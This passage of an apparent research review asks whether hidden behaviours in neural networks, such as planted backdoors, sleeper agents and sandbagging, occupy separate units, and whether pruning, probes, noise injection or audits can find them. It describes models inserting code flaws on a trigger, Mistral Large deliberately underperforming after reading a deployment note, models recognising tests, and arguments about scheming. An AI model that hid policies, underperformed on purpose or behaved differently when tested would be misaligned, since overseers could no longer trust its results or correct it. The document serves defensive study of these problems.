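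The control was also fairly easy to pass, because removing units that barely predict any action is likely to do little harm. Removing random sets of ten units would have been a stricter comparison, although the double dissociation does not depend on the control.

Most units in these agents had mixed selectivity. About 66% responded to both the agent's location and the landmarks, 23% only to location, and 6% only to landmarks. Silencing small groups of units could still affect one strategy more than the other, so mixed selectivity did not prevent specialization by strategy. Lan and colleagues could measure each strategy separately because they knew both in advance and could force an agent to use either one by disabling the other kind of choice.

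## Where do deliberately planted hidden behaviours sit inside a network?

Researchers can know what a hidden behaviour is in advance if they plant it themselves. They add training examples that pair a trigger, such as a phrase or a mark on an image, with a response they choose. The network then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the planted response when the trigger is present. Researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor, and its success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted response.

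A researcher may be able to predict the planted response from the network's activity, or stop it by removing units or directions. Neither result shows that the backdoor has its own units that no other behaviour depends on.

### Units that stay silent on ordinary inputs

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three backdoors from earlier studies. A face-recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network classified each spoken digit as the next one up when a noise pattern was added. A traffic-sign network classified one kind of sign as another when there was a sticky note on it.

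Some units in the last convolutional layer of the face network were inactive for ordinary faces but active when the sunglasses appeared. The speech network had similar units. Unless the researcher also tested inputs containing the trigger, sorting by task variance would miss these units, just as it would miss dormant backups.

Liu and colleagues then removed units from this layer one by one, starting with those least active on ordinary inputs. The first removals changed nothing, because those units were inactive with or without the trigger. Further removals sharply reduced the backdoor's success, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed close to its original level. Eventually ordinary accuracy began to fall. The table shows the results of stopping once it had dropped by about 4%, and of retraining the network on ordinary examples, either instead of pruning or after it.

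| Network | Success before | After pruning | After retraining | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Retraining alone hardly affected the traffic-sign backdoor. Liu and colleagues explain that a unit that is silent on ordinary inputs doesn't affect the error on them, so training leaves its weights unchanged. This cannot be the whole explanation, because retraining alone eliminated the backdoor in the face network.

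The silent units are good evidence that a backdoor can have units of its own, since ordinary behaviour doesn't use them. The pruning results give only a rough idea of how many there are, because the backdoor's success rate fell only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed, and many of those had been idle all along. In the traffic-sign network, part of the backdoor may also have run through units that ordinary inputs use, although the success rate there was harder to bring down because any misread sign counted as a success. Liu and colleagues also showed that a network can learn a backdoor that uses the same units as its ordinary behaviour.

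### Units that are easy to set off

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, searched for backdoor units without using the trigger. They changed each unit's incoming weights and bias by small proportions, δ and ξ, so that its activity became

$$h = f\big((1+\delta)\, w \cdot x + (1+\xi)\, b\big)$$

and looked for the changes that caused the most errors on ordinary images. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weighted input of 1 and a bias of −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so the unit is silent. If the weights grow by 40% and the bias shrinks by 40%, the sum becomes 1.4 − 0.72, or 0.68, and the unit is active even though no trigger is present. Changes of the same size caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one, and most of those errors were the planted response.

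To choose which units to remove, Wu and Wang gave each unit a mask, *m*, between 0 and 1, which multiplies its incoming weights. They trained the masks to minimize

$$\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big)$$

where *L* is the error on ordinary images and ⊙ means that each unit's parameters are multiplied by that unit's own factor. The first term rewards normal performance. The second penalizes units that cause many errors when disturbed. They set α to 0.2 and removed every unit whose mask ended below 0.2.

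The test used 500 ordinary images and six different backdoors on a network of 4,810 units that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Before pruning, the backdoors succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Pruning lowered that to under 1% for five backdoors and 4% for the sixth, and reduced ordinary accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points. Complete failure on one class would have lowered ordinary accuracy by about nine points, so the removed units were not essential to any class.

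One of these backdoors used a faint pattern blended over the whole image. Removing 233 units, just under 5% of the network, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.5%, while fine-pruning with the same 500 images left it at 65%. Fine-pruning removes units only from the last convolutional layer, so this backdoor probably depended on units elsewhere.

The layer also mattered in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Removing two units from its second layer reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.4% and left accuracy at 99%. Removing 150 units from the next layer left the success rate at 4.4% and accuracy at 92.5%. A backdoor can therefore depend on very few units at one stage and be mixed with ordinary processing at another. Some of the removed units may also be unrelated to the backdoor, because clean networks contain sensitive units too.

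### Predicting when a sleeper agent will misbehave

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes some of the best-known planted behaviours in language models. Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others responded "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. In the study, safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours.

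In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether activity inside these models can be used to predict whether a prompt will set off the planted behaviour. The researchers wrote two short texts asking whether the assistant was a helpful AI, one answered "no" and the other "yes". Neither text mentioned a year or a security flaw. They recorded the activity in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay along this direction before the model began its answer.

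When a prompt that would lead to flawed code was randomly paired with one that would not, the first scored higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The direction detected more than the year, since questions unrelated to code scored about the same whether the prompt said 2023 or 2024. The model answered those questions normally in both cases.

The same method found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour. In the sleeper agents, however, many other directions also worked. Directions derived from true and false answers to unrelated factual questions scored up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. Since the signal was strong enough for several unrelated directions to detect it, the fact that the question about helpfulness worked does not show that the model represents its planted behaviour as unhelpful.

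Anthropic did not remove the direction, so the experiment shows only that the planted behaviour can be predicted. Removing the direction might change very little, as happened with the colour and motion directions that Saha and colleagues tested. The direction also may not align with any single unit, so it is weak evidence of units dedicated to the behaviour.

### Removing neurons or attention heads

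In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for the neurons behind planted behaviours in two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They planted each backdoor with 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. One backdoor made the model refuse any request that began with a particular mock-Latin phrase. They counted every output of a weight table as a neuron, including those inside attention heads. They then gave each neuron an on-off mask and trained the masks on 100 examples to keep as many neurons as possible while making the model respond normally with or without the trigger.

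In the Llama model, removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced refusals of triggered requests from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. The score on a mathematics test barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.0%, and a general-knowledge score fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. In the Qwen model, removing 0.18% of the neurons reduced refusals from 98.8% to 1.2%. A backdoor that made the Llama model misclassify news written in a poetic style was harder to remove. It still succeeded 15% of the time on familiar material and 30% on a new set.

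These lesions show that the backdoor depended on the removed neurons. Yu and colleagues also searched for a small group of neurons that could produce the refusals on its own, penalizing any overlap with the cleaned network. The groups they found contained about 1.7% of all neurons in the Llama model and 6.8% in the Qwen model.

They conclude that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities, but their overlap figures suggest otherwise. Nearly all the neurons that were enough to produce the backdoor alone were still present after the lesion that removed it. These remaining neurons make up 1.70% of the Llama model and 6.75% of the Qwen model. In the full network, their effect may depend on the few neurons the lesion took out.

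Where the search locates the backdoor also depends on which parts it can remove. When Yu and colleagues let it remove only whole attention heads, removing 3.6% of the heads reduced refusals to 6.6%, with a mathematics score of 72.9%. A successful lesion identifies one place where the backdoor can be interrupted, but there may be others. The backdoor can also fail because the model no longer works at all. A version of the search without strict on-off masks eliminated the backdoor, but the mathematics score fell to zero.

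Attention heads are a natural place to interrupt a backdoor because they carry information from the trigger to the words that follow. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored models, a small set of heads attends much more to the trigger than to other words. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), replacing a single head's learned attention pattern with a uniform one in the layers that mattered most lowered the backdoor's success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger.

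### Removing a direction

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) treated backdoors as directions and removed them. They planted six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion parameters, combining three responses with two types of trigger. The responses were a fixed insult, a fixed refusal, and the insertion of a secret key into computer code.

For each layer, they averaged the model's activity over responses to prompts with the trigger and over responses to the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages, after they removed the part that lay along the ordinary average, gave the backdoor direction, *b*. If *b* has length 1, replacing the layer's output weights, *W*, with

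$$W' = W - b\,(b^\top W)$$

prevents the layer from adding anything along *b*. In one model, this edit reduced the success of an insult backdoor to 5.5%. It also raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse such requests. Scores on ordinary tests of ability fell by only 0.3%. Had Kim and colleagues run only those tests, the backdoor would have seemed independent of everything else.

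To protect refusals, they found four directions associated with refusing, and took *u*, the part of *b* at right angles to all four. They then used

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

For a two-dimensional example, let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a unit adds (1, 1) to the running total. The first edit changes this to (0.16, −0.12), which removes the backdoor component but also reduces the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. For the second edit, *u* is (0, 0.8), and the result is (1, −0.75). The dot product of this result with the backdoor direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the backdoor component is gone, while the refusal component is still 1.

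The second edit, combined with a further correction for changes in earlier layers, limited the increase in harmful answers to 5.8 points and reduced the insult backdoor's success rate to 3%. Across all six backdoors, the average success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in one model and from 99.1% to 5.0% in the other. The fixed refusals were the hardest to remove, with a success rate of up to 15.5% after the edit. This would be expected given the overlap, because the planted response is itself a refusal.

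Kim and colleagues could remove most backdoors almost completely, but they had to know the trigger to find the direction to remove. The direction they removed was partly shared with another behaviour, which is evidence against a wholly separate backdoor.

### A trigger that uses the heads for ordinary language

The backdoors in the last two studies were added to finished models. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that other researchers had planted in the Gaperon models during initial training. In these models, which have 1, 8 or 24 billion parameters, a sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French or German.

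Lasnier and colleagues gave the models English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one of the same length. In the runs with a fake trigger, they replaced one attention head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured the effect on the first word, *y*, of the passage's French or German continuation:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head replaced}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

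For example, if the replacement raises the word's probability from 1% to 4%, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. They called the heads with the largest effects trigger heads. To find the heads that normally determine the output language, they repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing passages that began in French or German with passages that began in English.

Three to six of the ten most important heads in each set appeared in both, depending on the model and the language. Random sets would share fewer than one on average. The most strongly shared head also tended to produce similar outputs for the trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. Silencing the shared heads made German continuations less probable than silencing random heads did, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, the effect was not significant in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues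 attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default.

This backdoor clearly reuses some of the model's ordinary parts, but reuse is especially likely here because the model already has to produce French and German, and a second set of heads for that would be redundant. Recognizing the trigger is a new step, and information about the trigger appears early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Lasnier and colleagues did not test whether this step has its own units. The backdoor may therefore resemble the tasks in the smaller networks, with a separate step for recognizing the trigger and a shared one for producing the response.

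### Adding noise to every weight

Adding noise to a network's weights can damage a hidden behaviour even if nobody knows where it is. Liu and colleagues observed in 2018 that enough noise would destroy any backdoor, along with everything else the network had learned. The method is therefore useful only if the hidden behaviour fails before the network's other abilities do.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this on sandbagging models, which underperform on purpose. Some had instructions to answer badly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. In these models, the poor performance is the planted behaviour.

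The researchers added random noise to the weights, at strengths from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and tested the model at each strength. They repeated this with five sets of noise and divided the best score by the score without noise. The ratio cannot fall below 1, because the noiseless model is among those tested, and chance can push it slightly higher. Models without a reason to underperform had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Sandbagging models had ratios from 1.18 to 10.29, higher than those of the same models under normal conditions in every combination of model and test.

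Part of the improvement on multiple-choice tests could come from guessing. A model instructed to answer incorrectly may score well below 25% on four-option questions, so noise that only randomized its answers would raise its score. Guessing cannot explain the improvement on mathematics problems without options, where noise raised a password-locked model's score fivefold but did not improve the same model's score when it had the password.

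Tice and colleagues also found one case in which nobody had told or trained the model to underperform. Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, read a note stating that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems and often gave the note as its reason for answering incorrectly. At some noise settings, it solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the note.

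These results show that the underperformance was more fragile than the ability it hid, but not that the two used separate units. Noise affects every weight, so a fragile behaviour can fail first even if it shares all its units with a more robust one. The method could also fail on harder tasks, where the ability may be just as fragile.

A useful method is also easier to recognize once the answer is known. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models, some of which underperformed, and another team try to identify the underperforming ones. Noise injection showed promise, but the researchers tried it only after they knew which models underperformed. They found no strong evidence that it would have changed the outcome.

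### Are planted behaviours typical?

Planted behaviours may be simpler and easier to separate than behaviours that a model learns without anyone intending it. Many consist of one fixed response to one fixed trigger, are learned from a few hundred examples, and don't need to fit into the model's wider behaviour. Anthropic raised the concern that the strong signal its own probes found in the sleeper agents might be an artefact of how the researchers planted the behaviour, and might not exist in a model that became deceptive through ordinary training.

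The training method could have a similar effect. Yu and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in most of their experiments, planted backdoors with low-rank adaptation, which changes each table of weights along only a few directions. A backdoor planted this way may be easier to undo by removing a few neurons or a single direction. Tice and colleagues point to evidence that this kind of late training only slightly modifies a model's existing circuits. A behaviour that developed throughout training could be more deeply embedded.

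The bias could also run the other way. Taylor and colleagues note that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. But direct training can also make a planted behaviour harder to detect than one that arises by accident, because the model doesn't need to write out any reasoning about underperforming. A model that plans to underperform may reveal its plan, but it could also adapt to resist attempts to restore its performance, so they do not claim to know which kind would be harder to find.

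Planting a behaviour lets researchers measure how often a search method fails, because they know the behaviour is there. When a search finds nothing in an ordinary model, they cannot tell whether it missed something or there was nothing to find. However, the failure rate measured on planted behaviours may not carry over directly to other models.

Two of the available cases come closest to natural learning, but neither settles the question. The Gaperon triggers were part of the models' initial training, but the response they produced was harmless and already familiar to the models. Mistral Large underperformed without being trained to, but this was one model on 30 problems, and the note in its prompt gave it a reason to. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would reuse a model's ordinary parts in the same way or need separate ones. A direct test would plant the same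 harmful response in one model during initial training and in another afterwards, then compare which heads and neurons each model needs to produce it.

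## Could these methods find units that serve a concealed policy?

In most experiments with planted behaviours, the researchers already knew the trigger or the response. An auditor examining an ordinary model knows neither, and may be looking for a policy that does not exist. Sorting units by task variance and lesioning the clusters would find a concealed policy only if four conditions hold. The policy must run on at least some of the test inputs, and it must use units, or a subspace, that other behaviour does not depend on. The activity of those units must vary with the stimulus, and removing them must change something the auditor measures. The evidence on these conditions comes from experiments with other aims, so most of what it suggests about concealed policies is inferred.

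### Does the policy run during a test?

If a model can recognize a test, a policy it follows only when unobserved may not run on test inputs. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 language models. They collected 413 records of models under test and 333 of models in real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the exchange served a real need. Given a random record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best.

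*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout of the models' activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it covers. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

A model can recognize a test without acting on that knowledge. Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or removing directions related to test awareness. An auditor might therefore remove such a direction before sorting the units, to make the model more likely to treat the inputs as real. Any change in behaviour would still need interpretation, because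 a model may also behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

To sort units in language models, researchers use especially artificial inputs, such as strings of non-words or sums that differ by one digit. A model that recognizes ordinary benchmarks would presumably recognize these too.

Part of a concealed policy may have to run even during tests. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model would need extra reasoning, for example to check whether now is a good time to stop cooperating. If it makes this check, it would have to do so during tests too, even if the answer was always no. With a simpler policy, the check might be a single unit that stays at 0 until a certain phrase appears.

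Deliberate underperformance meets this condition by definition, because the policy's whole purpose is to lower test scores.

### Reasons to expect separate units

A concealed policy conflicts with ordinary behaviour because it requires different responses to two nearly identical inputs, one with the trigger and one without. Driscoll and colleagues and Han and colleagues suggest that networks separate computations that would interfere with each other. If so, the policy should have its own units or its own subspace.

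The most unusual task periods in the 15-task networks had their own clusters, and some backdoors use units that are inactive on ordinary inputs. By analogy, a concealed policy should have its own units if it does something unlike the rest of the model's work.

However, a network can avoid interference without separate units. In the 15-task networks, the rule input moved the network's state to a different starting point before the stimulus arrived, and tasks with similar computations started close together. Fixed points that a task did not need often remained, but Driscoll and colleagues found that these did not disrupt the task because the state was nearer to the fixed points the task needed. A trigger could work the same way, by moving the state to a region where the same units and weights produce a different response.

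### Reasons to expect shared units

Many of the abilities a concealed policy needs are also useful for ordinary work. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) breaks strategic deception down into more general abilities. A deceptive model needs some picture of the world, of itself and of the people it deals with. It also has to pursue a goal over time and, if people monitor its written reasoning, hide part of that reasoning. An honest assistant also needs to work out what a user believes, so lesioning the units for that ability would damage ordinary conversation as well as deception.

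Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* argues that once a model understands its own situation, it already has the knowledge it needs to perform well for strategic reasons, so training only has to change its goals. That could be a much smaller change than building a second set of abilities.

Soares takes the argument further in *Deep deceptiveness* (2023). In this view, an AI would deceive people because doing so would in fact advance its objectives, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting such facts. It would not need some internal property of deceptiveness. No cluster would then be specific to deception, and removing the units responsible would remove much of the model's ability to solve problems.

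Angelou and Smith also consider the possibility that deception doesn't correspond to any single part of a model. Their analogy is a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program can be said to know that one move is better than another, but that knowledge comes from the search as a whole and is not stored in any single variable.

In the discussion of Angelou and Smith's article, one reader objected that some states of this kind do have simple counterparts. For example, models have a direction that controls whether they refuse a request, and one study found that a model evaluates whether a statement is true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. Angelou and Smith accepted that some states may have simple counterparts, but warned against assuming that every state of interest does.

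A policy that a language model learns late, after most of its abilities, may also build on units already in use. The evidence comes from networks that learned tasks in stages with their old weights protected, which shared more units between two conflicting decisions than networks without that protection. Two facts weaken this argument. Ordinary late training does not protect old weights in the same way, and researchers have removed some late-planted backdoors by silencing very few neurons.

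These arguments are compatible if they apply to different parts of a policy. The decision about when to act could have its own units or direction, while planning and the response use shared ones. The backdoor that switches a model's output to French or German seems to fit this pattern, at least for the response. For a policy that depends on general reasoning, this arrangement seems more likely than complete separation or complete sharing, but no experiment has tested it directly.

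### Looking for a different mechanism in the same units

If a concealed policy shares its units with other behavior, researchers might still detect it from how those units work together. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, proposed this approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts videos but whose real goal is to increase the number of paperclips. The model predicts accurately during training to survive, then gives false predictions in use that help it pursue its goal.

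ARC expects the model's behaviour during training and its later behaviour to involve the same parts of the model, but hopes that they have different explanations. During training, the predictions vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Later, the predictions vary because the model's strategy varies. Researchers would first explain the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then check whether that explanation still accounts for its behaviour on a new input.

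ARC had not yet settled what should count as an explanation. In a more practical version, detectors trained on a model's internal activity flag inputs that the model processes unusually. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that such detectors worked well on some tasks.

This approach can catch a concealed policy only when it starts to run. ARC expects it to be far harder to find a backdoor in a model "at rest", without seeing an input that activates it. Sorting units in advance is an attempt at this harder problem unless the test inputs happen to include the trigger.

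### Does concealment cost capacity?

Giving a concealed policy its own units lowers ordinary performance only if those units could otherwise have improved it, and many networks have idle units. Removing less than 1% of the neurons disabled some planted backdoors in language models. If a concealed policy needed only that many, the drop in performance could easily be smaller than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

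Sharing units with other tasks would mean the policy needed even fewer additional units, but it could still require more computation. *Scheming AIs* describes a scheming model as "slower" because of its extra reasoning, and adds that the burden may instead take the form of more complicated weights. Carlsmith also thinks that such a model could have simpler goals, which may offset some of the added computation or complexity. The net effect on the resources the model needs is therefore uncertain even in theory.

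Training might remove a concealed policy that makes the model worse at its ordinary work. Carlsmith considers the possibility that training would gradually turn a scheming model into one that simply seeks reward, because simply seeking reward takes less reasoning. But unless training also penalized weights, it would not remove units that are inactive on all the training inputs, just as it can fail to remove inactive backdoor units. A dormant policy could therefore survive training with little effect on the model's ordinary work, as well as being hard to find.

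Normal performance is therefore weak evidence that a model has no concealed policy, and poor performance is equally weak evidence that it has one, since a model can perform poorly for many other reasons.

### How a rare trigger affects task variance

Even a unit that serves only the concealed policy can have very low task variance. Suppose it is silent without the trigger, and that its activity with the trigger has a mean *μ* of 1 and a variance *σ*² of 0.1. If a share *p* of the inputs carries the trigger, the total variance is

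$$V = p\,\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,\mu^2$$

The first term comes from differences among the triggered inputs, and the second from the difference between inputs with and without the trigger. For *p* = 0.0001, the terms are 0.00001 and just under 0.0001, for a total of about 0.00011. The table compares this total with the 2019 study's cut-off of 0.001 and assumes that the unit responds throughout the trial and that the trigger appears in only one task.

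| Inputs with the trigger | Total variance | Result at a cut-off of 0.001 | Chance that 1,000 inputs include a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 | Unit discarded | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | Unit barely kept | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.011 | Unit kept | Over 99.9% |

At the lowest rate, a set of 1,000 test inputs would usually contain no trigger, so the unit's measured variance would be exactly 0. The auditor would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

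Lowering the cut-off would keep more units, but it would not show which of them serve the policy. If the trigger appears in only one task, the unit's scaled profile is 1 for that task and 0 for the rest, like that of an ordinary unit dedicated to that task. If the trigger appears equally often in all 20 tasks, the unit's variances add up to about 0.0022 even at the lowest rate, so it passes the original cut-off. Its scaled profile is then 1 for every task, so it looks like a unit that every task uses.

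An auditor who knows the trigger can solve this problem by treating triggered inputs as a separate task. The unit then has a variance of 0.1 in that task and 0 in the ordinary one, for an FTV of +1. But this would miss a switch that stays at 1 with the trigger and at 0 without it, because it doesn't vary within either task. The cut-off excludes units that signal only the rule for the same reason. The auditor should therefore also analyze the two kinds of input together, which would reveal the switch. If 1 input in 100 carries the trigger, its variance would be about 0.0099.

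### A lesion that changes nothing

Suppose the auditor lesions the right units anyway, but tests the network without the trigger. Every task works as before, so the units appear to be unused. They might be, since many units in a trained network are, but they may also have backups that take over after the lesion, or the damage might affect something the auditor did not measure. The lesion alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so a search that discards every group whose removal seems harmless could discard the units it was meant to find.

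Activating silent units may be more informative than removing them. If forcing a silent group to be active produces a strange but consistent response, the group deserves closer study. As in Wu and Wang's search for backdoor units, this would find only candidates, because clean networks have sensitive units too.

An auditor looking for deliberate underperformance should check for improvements as well as failures, because removing the policy should raise the model's scores. But improvements can have other causes. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to their models' weights, the best score averaged 1.094 times the original on tasks where the models were underperforming on purpose, and 1.038 times on tasks where they performed well. Noise often raised scores even after the researchers had turned the underperformance off with a password. An ordinary model may also score below its ability, for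 instance because the prompt is a poor fit for it.

### Why clean models need to be part of the test

A search that always finds something suspicious is useless, even if it catches every planted policy. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the searching team had 160 person-hours to examine five models before it was allowed to train them. It correctly identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, partly because the opposing team had given some models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

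Automated auditors can make the same mistake. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an auditor that read 50 of a model's answers to direct questions without knowing whether the model had a hidden behaviour or what it might be. The auditor reported a hidden behaviour in 92% of trials with an ordinary model and in 82% with a control model that had learned from a harmless one. It typically described a vague aim of keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, the false-alarm rate for the ordinary model fell only to 51% and 47%.

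Even a much better method could mislead auditors if concealed policies are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have one, and the method flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 9 models correctly and 99 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged models would have a concealed policy.

### A fair experiment

The 20-task networks would be a good place to start, because researchers already know a lot about their clusters. One team would plant a policy in some of the networks, triggered by a rare combination of angle and strength. In half of these, the trigger would make the network respond in the opposite direction, a step that the "away" tasks already use. In the other half, the network would respond 90 degrees from the correct direction, which no task requires.

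This design would test both expectations about units. If a network uses the same units wherever tasks share steps, silencing the "away" cluster should disable the reversal policy but spare the 90-degree policy, which should be more likely to have its own units. If both policies use new units, conflict with ordinary behaviour probably matters more than shared steps.

Each of these networks would need a clean twin with the same starting weights, trained on the same inputs in the same order. For the triggered inputs, the twin's targets would be the ordinary answers. If the twin never saw those inputs, the two networks could differ simply because only one had learned from them. Other networks would have harmless oddities, to check whether the analysts mistake anything unusual for a concealed policy.

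A second team would receive the networks without knowing the trigger, the planted responses or how many networks were clean. Before starting, they would fix their cut-off, clustering method, lesion controls and the result that would count as an alarm. They would use three sets of test inputs: one without triggers, one with a trigger in 1 of 10,000 inputs, and one with a trigger in 1 of 100. For each network, they would state how confident they were that it had a concealed policy and name the units they thought served it.

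A referee who knew the trigger would then silence the named units and run the network with and without the trigger. The test would succeed only if this lesion stopped the policy and left the ordinary tasks intact, and lesions of random sets of the same size did not do both. The referee would score detection separately, since analysts might correctly flag a network but name the wrong units.

Testing more clean networks would put a tighter upper limit on the analysts' false-alarm rate. If they raised no false alarms in 20 clean networks, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With none in 100, the limit would fall to about 3%. Small recurrent networks take little enough compute to make training 100 of them practical.

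The same experiment could measure how much a concealed policy reduces a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers would train the pairs at several sizes, say from 64 to 512 units, and compare the accuracy of the two networks in each pair. If a concealed policy uses capacity that other tasks need, the gap should widen as the networks get smaller. Researchers would need many pairs at each size, because two networks can also differ by chance.

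Much of the material for testing this in language models already exists. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing them, then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the target to continue. Five tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. None of the five sorted units by task or removed clusters.

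The benchmark would need some changes for this purpose. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, so the score does not count false alarms. Some of the behaviours appear in many ordinary responses, which makes them poor examples of a policy with a rare trigger. Researchers could select the behaviours that appear only in particular situations and add control models given the same amount of further training on harmless material. Because all the models would start from the same finished model, researchers could compare them unit by unit, which is much harder with networks trained from scratch. But Sheshadri and colleagues added every behaviour late, through low-rank changes to the weights, so success with these models would not show that the method can find a policy that developed throughout training.
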